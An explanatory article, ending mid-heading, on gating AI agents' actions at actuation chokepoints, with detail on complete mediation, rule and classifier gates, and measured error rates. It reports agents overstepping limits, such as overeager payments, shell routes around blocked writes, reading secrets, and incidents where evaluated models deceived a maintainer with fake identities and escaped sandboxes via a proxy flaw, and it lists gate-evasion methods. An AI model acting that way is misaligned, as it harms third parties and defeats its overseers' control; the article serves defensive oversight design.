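# Actuation chokepoints as an oversight strategy for autonomous AI agents

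## What an actuation chokepoint is

An actuation chokepoint is a narrow point that an AI agent's action must pass through before it affects the world, such as the bank interface that sends a payment, the system that releases software, the mail server, or the controller that opens a valve. Engineers use "actuation" to mean turning a signal into a real change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Whoever is responsible for the agent can put a check at each chokepoint. People disagree about how much safety these checks provide when nobody can be sure why the agent acted.

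### One invoice, from request to payment

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to pay approved invoices. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also works through this example. A clerk asks the agent to pay $420 for printer supplies. A harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools, combines the clerk's request, the company's standing instructions and the text of the invoice into one input. The model writes in its reasoning that the invoice matches a purchase order, the supplier is on the approved list and payment is due on Friday. Then it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount.

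A tool call is only text, so nothing outside the agent's workspace has changed yet. The money moves when ordinary software takes that text, attaches the company's credentials and sends an instruction to the bank. The bank's response goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle starts again. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the same loop in general terms and places the danger at the tool-use stage, where a bad plan becomes a real-world event.

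When an agent makes a payment, an overseer could examine four things. The first is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output, which researchers can only partly interpret. The second is the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working out what to do. OpenAI finds these traces generally readable today but warns that this may not last. The third is the tool call, which gives the payee and the amount but not the motive. The fourth is the effect, a line on the bank statement, which is the best evidence of what happened but comes too late to prevent it. The tool call and its execution are therefore the last point at which somebody can examine a definite action and still stop it.

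### The gate

A gate is the mechanism at a chokepoint that allows, blocks, delays or escalates an action before it takes effect. Díaz and colleagues describe one type, the policy engine, which applies fixed rules outside the model's reasoning. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm any purchase between $100 and $500. The order for printer supplies would wait at this gate until the clerk approved it.

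*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism as a cycle. Let s be the current state (say, the total the agent has paid out today) and t the tool call it proposes. The gate suspends t and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy Π then maps s′ to Allow or Block. On Allow, the call runs and s′ becomes the current state. On Block, the gate discards s′ and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else. For example, if the agent has already paid out $4,800 and the daily limit is $5,000, a $420 payment would bring the total to $5,220. The gate blocks it, though it would have allowed the same payment earlier in the day, when the total was lower.

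An actuation chokepoint works only if it checks an action before the action takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) does this for system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, by intercepting each one before the system executes it. A denied operation therefore never takes effect, whereas software that reacts to events after observing them can only limit the damage. Delaying an action requires more machinery than denying it. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) can hold an outgoing effect while the agent keeps working, then release it or drop it. This works for an email, but if the agent needs the answer to a request before it can continue, the gate has to decide immediately.

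The gate's position also matters because it determines which operations are visible and which effects the gate can block, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A gate on tool calls may receive only the name of a script, while a gate in the operating system receives every file and network request the script makes. A gate at the bank receives the account and the amount but not the invoice. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. This is sound advice for enforcing a payment cap but less helpful for judging whether anyone wanted the payment.

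### The case for checking actions

There is a good argument for relying on gates. An agent harms somebody only by producing an effect. For example, an agent that wrote about embezzlement but moved no money would not have embezzled anything. Effects pass through few points because money, software and messages travel through systems that organisations already run. A check at those points works whatever reasoning led to the action, so the overseer does not have to determine what happened inside the model.

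The premise that harm requires an effect is true if "effect" includes information getting out. OpenAI's guide describes an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and they could still get out through any other permitted path.

The best numbers for the premise about few points come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 8,000 of the sampled calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and 80% of the sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, gives a short list of irreversible actions: starting financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. So the strictest checks might apply to only a small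 share of calls. But even a few irreversible actions could take many routes, since the same email could be sent through a mail tool, a browser or a script. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify the calls and analysed each one in isolation, so the 0.8% figure doesn't account for the combined effect of a series of reversible calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in the company's programming agent, argues that motive does not matter because the defence against a dangerous action is to block it, whatever the cause. This is right about blocking, but the cause does matter for the harder task of recognising which actions to block.

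### The reference monitor

Compulsory checks of this sort are much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a user with a legitimate account who could write programs, so keeping outsiders out would not solve the problem. An AI agent with company credentials is in much the same position as that user. Anderson's panel recommended building on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

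Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any program allowed to skip it becomes part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

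GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, met none of the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. Even if the supervisor counts as the monitor, it was far too big to test, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, and penetration teams had already broken into it.

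Agent gates often meet these requirements only in part. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing authorisation rules, assumes that the agent cannot change the policy or issue approvals, and that all relevant sends and writes pass through a point its model covers. *AgentBouncer* also refers to the reference monitor concept, but it uses a fixed profile only for common cases and a language model for the rest. Nobody can test a language model as completely as Anderson requires. A designer may keep the intercepting code small and verifiable but rely on a judge that is neither, in which case only the intercepting code qualifies as a reference monitor.

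Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules it has. In one of *Agenra*'s examples, the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up an address but gets the wrong address because an attacker has compromised the directory. Similarly, if somebody replaced an account number in the supplier list, the invoice agent's payment would go to the wrong account and still satisfy every rule. Anderson likewise left user identification, physical security and the protection of communications outside the concept, for others to get right.

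The requirement that the check always run is called complete mediation. Every protected operation must go through the check, whatever route a program takes, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate for tool calls in an operating system's kernel, uses the term in the sense that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It is also a rare case in which the paths were counted. An early version reported that all 123 paths were mediated. A rebuilt test then found 59 synchronous paths from agent to system, of which 43 were mediated, and the author withdrew the original claim.

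### Watching and stopping

A gate does a different job from a log or a dashboard. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which operates beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, from oversight, which works through policy or after the event and often aims at detection and repair. A manager who notices on a screen that the agent has paid $42,000 instead of $420 is exercising oversight, while a hold that keeps the money in the account until the manager has reviewed the payment is control. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight aimed at prevention needs a control behind it. For example, an alarm about a wrong payment can help prevent it only if someone can still stop the payment.

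The research institute Data & Society (2026) uses "oversight" more broadly, to cover steering (shaping the agent's task and permissions in advance), monitoring during the work, and auditing afterwards. Its fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory still led it to a similar conclusion, that effective oversight requires meaningful control of the system and timely intervention as well as observation.

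Stopping an agent requires both ending its task and revoking its credentials, as OpenAI's guide points out. Ending the task may leave a token, a temporary credential, valid at another service, and revoking the credential does not halt work already under way. An accounts department that can do only one of these has less control than it probably thinks.

According to Manheim and Homewood, control also depends on clearly defined limits or on immediate human judgment about what to allow. A $500 cap is much easier to define than "the sort of payment the clerk had in mind."

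### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The most ordinary is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, OpenAI's invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within limits, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Another reason is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect and, for instance, pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. The third is prompt injection, where the agent reads material containing hidden instructions, such as a line in the invoice file that gives a different bank account. Lastly, a misaligned model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote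 when it introduced the gate that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for such behaviour.

A gate can recognise overeagerness only by checking the payment against what the user wanted, because the renewal would be a legitimate payment if the clerk had asked for it. The agent's motive adds little here, since there is no hostile reasoning to find. Recognising an honest mistake requires facts, such as which supplier the purchase order names. An injected payment will often conflict with the user's request, whatever text prompted it.

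Anthropic built its gate on roughly this basis. The classifier that judges an action sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. In a trial with tool calls alone, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so it needed the user's messages too. With both inputs, the full system let through 17% of a small set of real overeager actions.

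An agent's intent matters most when it has a goal of its own. A gate can block an obvious theft without knowing the agent's motive. But an agent with its own goal could make weeks of payments that all match a request, and those payments would look the same as a faithful agent's. Motive also matters after a block, because the same blocked tool call could come from a clumsy agent, which needs better instructions, or from one working against its owner, which needs to be taken out of service.

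*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposal for securing agents at the moment of action, holds that security decisions depend on why an agent acts as well as what it does. But the context it would collect is the user's original request, earlier actions, the data accessed and tool outputs, all of which a gate can have without the reasoning trace. *Kairos* is less optimistic, arguing that authorisation often depends on intent that a monitor cannot specify in advance, so a gate that can only allow or refuse an action must err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

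Anthropic regards the gate as a complement to inspecting the agent's reasoning, not a replacement for it. The gate can stop a forbidden action even when the model concealed its motive, and someone reading the reasoning trace can catch a bad motive behind actions that look harmless. The gate would neither complement nor replace inspection if harm could regularly pass the gate and leave no sign in the trace.

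Three methods can defeat a gate even when it checks every action and nobody has tampered with it. In action splitting, an agent reaches a forbidden total through actions that the gate allows individually. A delayed trigger makes an approved action cause harm later, at a set time or when some condition is met. A side channel carries information out through something not built for that purpose, such as the timing of otherwise ordinary payments.

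## Finding every route to the world and making the gate unavoidable

Many agents have no gate that checks every action, because their designers put checks on the tools they expected the agent to use and left other routes open. Building such a gate means first listing the effects that matter, then tracing every route by which the agent could produce them, removing the routes it does not need, putting the gate on the rest, and finally keeping the credentials with the gate so that the agent cannot act without it.

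### Effects first, then routes

The inventory should start from effects, because a list of tools goes out of date whenever somebody installs an extension. For the invoice agent, the effects that matter are money leaving the account, messages leaving the company, changes to the supplier list, confidential data reaching an outsider, and changes to the agent's own permissions. *AgentBouncer* starts from a similar list for programming agents: damage to the machine, theft or destruction of data, an outsider taking control of the machine, and use of the machine against third parties. Harm to third parties is easy to overlook because the agent's owner may never notice it.

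The overseer traces routes backwards from each effect. For payments, the overseer needs to know which accounts can send money, which programs hold their login details, and which of those programs the agent can start or send instructions to.

Some routes become visible only when someone traces a task from start to finish. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, an assistant prepares a report for a partner. It reads company records, may pass them to an online analysis service, shares a draft with a second agent for review, and emails the report to the partner. Someone who listed only the final email would miss the analysis service, which could receive the records before anyone has approved a release.

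The survey proposes writing an "effect contract" for each tool operation, which lists the resources the operation can access, what data it can send and to whom, and what it can change in other systems. A gate could then compare the contract with the policy before the call runs. The gate will miss any effect the contract leaves out, and it will block useful work if the contract lists effects the tool cannot have. Somebody also has to keep the contracts up to date, because a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service has a new effect even if its name and inputs stay the same. It is still unclear how accurate such contracts would be in practice.

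### Checks on single tools

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for unguarded routes by treating agents as operating systems. An agent that manages files, starts programs, uses the network and loads extensions does much of an operating system's job. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, covering both functions, such as reading files, and protections, such as limits on memory, and searched product documentation, source code and the research literature for their equivalents in agents. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning the function exists but its protection depends on the model obeying instructions or on a check that another route bypasses.

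These totals are a rough guide, because a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary and 84 of the verdicts come from analysing documentation and design without running anything.

The study's thirteen experiments are better evidence. They tested 25 of the mechanisms on three command-line programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of what a model decided. In others, a real model chose the actions. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined the description of seven and changed the verdict on two.

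One experiment tested whether three agents could write a file outside their assigned folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even in the most permissive mode. But all three agents also had a shell, which runs any command it receives, and in that mode a shell command could write the same file. When a real model ran Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

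This breaks complete mediation because the requirement applies to the operation, while the check applies to only one way of performing it. In practice, "do not write outside this folder" has become "do not use the file tool to write outside this folder." An ordinary program might stop when it got the error, but an agent can read the refusal and try another route to finish its task, even without a hostile motive. Checking nine routes out of ten may therefore provide much less than ninety per cent of the protection.

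The researchers found the same gap in network access. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which host the agent was contacting, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents. With a real model making the decisions, Codex CLI's agent reached that host in all five runs, Gemini CLI's reached it in one, and Claude Code's never tried. All three were running the same model, so the difference probably came from their instructions and tools. An overseer should not count Claude Code's clean record as a control, because it depended on the model's choice.

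Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task, are routes too. In all 45 runs of another test, a sub-agent could write outside the folder exactly when its parent could.

The experiments used one model and particular versions of each product, and the shell result holds for the permissive mode. In stricter modes, Claude Code asks for approval and Codex CLI uses a sandbox, a confined environment that the operating system's kernel enforces. A kernel sandbox comes closer to complete mediation because it confines the process whichever tool the agent uses.

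### Routes worth removing

Removing a route is usually better than guarding it, because nobody then has to judge what passes through it. An invoice agent with no shell and no browser has fewer ways to send an email. *AgentBouncer* applies this to the network by blocking every outgoing connection except those to the machine itself and to a single proxy, a program that relays network requests. The proxy is then the only network route off the machine, so the gate goes there.

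The routes an agent needs depend on how it does the task. The assistant in the survey's example could analyse the records on the company's own machine or send them to the online service. The second plan might need every permission it includes, but if analysing the records locally gives a good enough report, the task doesn't need the online service. The survey therefore recommends looking for an adequate plan within the existing permissions before asking anyone to extend them.

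Removing too many of an agent's possible actions can keep it from doing its work. In one test of *AgentBouncer*, the gate allowed only a fixed list of generally harmless operations. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of programming tasks, down from 72.94%, mainly because it could no longer edit the code.

### The AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, left agents a route to the open internet while measuring how well they could attack simulated computer networks. It wanted realistic results, so it let the agents download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) documents 19 unsanctioned actions that agents aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and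 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

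The activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI took days to detect the activity because it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

No agent broke out of the sandbox that separated it from AISI's other systems, but the agents were allowed to use the open internet, and that route had no gate. The project's own code review stopped the malicious code, but an overseer can't rely on outsiders to be that careful.

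In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people. But in some runs an agent behaved this way despite having the instructions it needed, so a better prompt would probably not have been enough.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI was then able to resume most evaluations, though it calls these changes a first phase. The most useful change for other overseers, which AISI had announced in August,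 is that internet access is no longer a default and someone must justify granting it.

### Where to put the gate

A designer can put a gate at any of four levels on the routes that remain.

| Level | What the gate receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and inputs, plus the user's request if the designer supplies it | What a tool or script does once it is running |
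| Operating-system call | Each file, process and network operation, whichever tool caused it | The content of encrypted traffic and the business purpose of an operation |
| Network proxy | The destination and, for web requests it can decrypt, the full address and content | Changes on the machine itself |
| Receiving service | Every request made to that service, by any route | The reason for the request and anything done elsewhere |

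The main weakness of a gate on tool calls is that a call may not show what the tool will do. One test attack in *AgentBouncer* uses a tool that checks a proposed code change, as described, and then deletes a system file. Both the call and its output look harmless. A gate on operating-system calls receives the deletion as a separate request and can refuse it while letting the tool finish its legitimate work.

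The full test set combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting an agent to carry them out: instructions injected into the task, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine, and a code repository whose tests trigger the attack when run. Without a gate, 99.41% of the 340 attacks succeeded; with *AgentBouncer*, 10.59% did. The results for malicious tools show why the level at which actions are checked matters. *AgentBouncer* let 7.06% of those attacks through, compared with 89.41% for AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to tool calls, and 100% for Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan.

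One gate on tool calls, LlamaGuard-Tool, came close to *AgentBouncer* overall, but only by refusing most of the agent's work. It relies on a safety classifier and limited successful attacks to 11.47%. When there was no attack, the agent completed only 1.18% of its tasks. *AgentBouncer*'s developers built the attack set and had to adapt some of the rival systems, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. The basic problem should still apply, because a check on a tool call cannot use information that the call does not contain.

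Operating-system calls are numerous, and each carries little context. A typical task required about 28,000 decisions. Sending them all to a language model would have taken 25.5 hours per task, so fixed rules and stored decisions handled all but about eight. With this approach, the gate took 47 seconds and cost less than half a cent per task.

Most of the 36 attacks that got through involved steps that don't look clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file. In another group, 20 attacks wrote malicious commands into a settings file. The gate received the file's name but not its text, and 5 of the 20 succeeded.

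Network traffic is particularly hard to judge from operating-system calls. Installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as an encrypted connection to a numerical address. *AgentBouncer* therefore uses its proxy to decrypt web requests and recover their full address and content. In one attack on a configuration file, the gate usually let the agent read the file but blocked every attempt to send its contents to an unrelated host. AgentSentinel, a monitor that receives neither the full address nor the content, judged the connection to the attacker safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, while *AgentBouncer* did so in two. The proxy helps less with other kinds of traffic, where it may supply only the destination host and port.

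Decrypting a web request may not reveal what action it carries out, such as a purchase. ceLLMate, a system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, links such actions to the web requests that carry them out, so its checks can only be as good as those links.

The receiving service has the most complete coverage of the actions it handles. For example, every payment from an account reaches the bank, whichever route the agent took. But the service can enforce only the limits it is given. In another of the survey's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also accept a message to Bob.

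The survey gives a formal condition that this arrangement violates. Let P be the approved policy and M(P) the credentials and rules that implement it. Let E(M(P)) be the effects that those controls allow, and let α translate these effects into the policy's terms. The implementation preserves the policy's restrictions only if

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The controls allow mail to Bob and the policy doesn't, so the condition fails. An implementation that blocked some permitted mail would still satisfy it, at the cost of useful work.

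Two levels of control make sense for the invoice agent. The bank can enforce the payment cap and the list of approved payees on payments made by any route. A gate on the payment tool can compare each payment with the invoice and the clerk's request.

### Keeping the credentials with the gate

Even a careful inventory will probably miss something, as the early test of *Governed MCP* did. Keeping credentials with the gate limits the damage from a missed route. If only the gate holds the bank account's credentials, an agent that finds a missed route can still send the bank a request, but the bank will refuse it.

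The survey describes two systems that work this way. In SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A custodian, a separate program that holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out that operation itself. MiniScope makes requests on the agent's behalf during a session without giving the agent reusable credentials. It cancels the session's tokens if the user withdraws the authorisation behind them.

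Each approval should apply to a particular operation. A gate that attached the company's bank login to any request from the agent would keep the password secret, but the agent could spend the money as freely as if it had the password.

The agent must also be unable to get the credentials from the machine it runs on. Programs often receive their keys through environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Li and colleagues found that, under all three agents, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When they asked the agents, running real models, to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked it every time, though this too depended on the model's behavior. Running the gate under a different user account or on a different machine is safer.

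A leaked credential does less harm if it expires soon. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. The guidance covers testing environments, but the same precautions make sense for deployed agents.

Custody can't prevent effects that don't require the owner's credentials. In the AISI incident, an agent created its own identities on a public platform, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Stopping that would have required a gate on the network route or a check by the platform.

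### Defending the gate

A gate on an agent's only route out of its network is an obvious target. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package-installation proxy that was their only permitted network route. The models then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI has since moved towards removing the route. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes offline environments, several layers of isolation, and tests in which the company's strongest models tried to get through the boundaries. Layers help because a flaw in one does not necessarily expose everything behind it.

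The agent should also be unable to change the gate or the records it relies on. *AgentBouncer* runs in a separate container from the tools it supervises. Li and colleagues found that all three programming agents could write to their own settings files in the permissive mode, though they did not test whether the new settings took effect. They also planted a forged entry in each agent's saved transcript, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed. A gate that uses the user's messages to judge what the user wanted could be misled in the same way, so it needs its own copy of those messages, stored where the agent cannot write.

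Designers also have to decide what happens when the gate fails. Claude Code and Codex CLI can both use a language model to review actions, and the researchers tested each reviewer with five kinds of failure, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. The software blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. That is the right default for an irreversible action, because otherwise anyone who could crash the reviewer could get the action through. The researchers did not try to persuade either reviewer to approve something harmful, so the test is little evidence of how well the reviewers judge actions.

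*Securing AI testing environments* advises operators to test emergency shutdown before they need it. The results for Claude Code support this advice, since its command for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from the list, but the process kept running.

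## Deciding what passes: rules, classifiers and human approval

A gate that covers every route still needs a method for determining which actions to allow. The method can be a fixed rule, a classifier (here, a model that judges each action) or a person's approval. Fixed rules suit limits that someone can state exactly in advance, such as a payment cap. Classifiers suit large numbers of actions that are acceptable only if the user wanted them. People should decide the few cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and they need enough information and time to decide well.

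### A rule written out

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this rule for an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here any transfer the agent is about to make. The check is a condition. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies when the recipient isn't a family member. The user must then confirm the transfer before it goes through. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider its plan.

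The difficult part is writing the small program `is_to_family_member`. Wang and colleagues describe a user who regularly sends money to a son called Bob and might later know another Bob, such as a new employee. If the program compared names, it would allow a transfer to the wrong Bob, which comparing account numbers would prevent.

Rules are fast to check. Evaluating AgentSpec's rules took about three milliseconds for a programming agent whose tasks averaged 25 seconds. The rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe code executions in tests, but Wang and colleagues had written them from descriptions of the same risks. Rules are less useful against dangers nobody has described, such as the malicious tools that usually got past AgentSpec in the *AgentBouncer* tests.

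A model can also write the rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules from a small set of examples, and those rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some failures came from rules that protected only the files named in the examples. One rule for a household robot banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant.

### Blocking whatever no rule allows

An AgentSpec rule affects only the actions that match it, and all other actions go ahead. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite default and blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its inputs, such as an exact recipient or a maximum amount. If a call matches both a rule that allows it and a rule that forbids it, the call is blocked.

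In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list tells the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent's policy allows the agent to read recent emails and send Slack messages to the user, but it has no rule for sending email. Progent therefore blocks the forwarding and returns an error message, and the agent then sends the summary.

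Writing a new policy for every task would take too long, so Progent has a model draft one from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. The model may read the hidden instruction as well, so it can't have the final say. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, which in one set of tests meant 6% of changes.

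Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The system automatically approved every proposed policy expansion, so the result reflects how well the model wrote policies, not the approval step. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hand-written policies are prone to error and automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver reduces that dependence because a deceived model can't widen the policy unnoticed, but somebody still has to recognise a bad request for more permission.

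A policy also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

Many restrictions people want are hard to write as rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules developers wrote in plain language for Claude Code. An automated count found that the product's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of them, and human reviewers' labels supported a lower figure. For instance, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, but the permission rules match commands, paths and domains. A classifier can try to judge such cases.

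### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sends an action to a classifier only after simpler checks fail to settle whether to allow it. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode checks an action against rules before sending it to the classifier. A fixed allowlist lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules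 in effect allowed anything.

The agent may edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check, because version control keeps earlier copies that a person can compare and restore. But changes to protected files, including Claude Code's own configuration, go to the classifier, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

Shell commands, web requests and most other actions also go to the classifier, which works in two stages. In the first stage, the classifier gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Any action it allows then runs. If it blocks an action, it reviews the same material in a second stage, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Neither stage receives the agent's reasoning.

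When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic originally included the reason, but in most sessions the agent now gets only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. An explanation helps an agent correct an honest mistake, but it also gives the agent information about what the gate will accept.

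After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total, so an agent can't avoid escalation indefinitely by mixing blocked attempts with ordinary work. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so reaching a limit doesn't show that the agent is malicious.

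Unattended runs are different because there may be nobody to ask. In the March 2026 design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Anyone who relied on the limit to end an unattended run now needs a separate way to stop it.

### The error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

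| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two receives only the actions that stage one blocked, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. It can reverse a mistaken block, but it can also release a dangerous action, and it cannot catch dangerous actions that stage one allowed.

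The 17% figure comes from real actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. But with only 52 cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The figures are also for an older classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with Sonnet 5 as the default.

### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request to clean up as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to correct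 this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Consent is harder to judge than danger because the user's request often leaves unclear what they have authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three products on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes deleting someone else's and the checker approves.

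Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. These rates are much worse than Anthropic's, largely because of how the tasks were written. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the restriction appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so the checkers had no way to apply it, although a cautious checker could have asked.

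The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and reran the checkers on the same 132 actions. Misses fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the product. False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. A stricter threshold would have reduced misses but blocked more legitimate work, so the drop in both error rates came from the added information. Switching to a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code appeared to improve only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, and the product treats a refusal as a block.

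The added sentences came from the answer key, so they show what a checker can do when the user states the scope perfectly. Even so, clearer requests look like the easiest improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. For example, a clerk could tell the invoice agent to pay only invoices due this week, from approved suppliers, out of one named account. Instructions this precise could mostly be written as fixed rules too.

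Claude Code's classifier respects a limit that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Anthropic has also added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside the company. For these, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

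### What people catch

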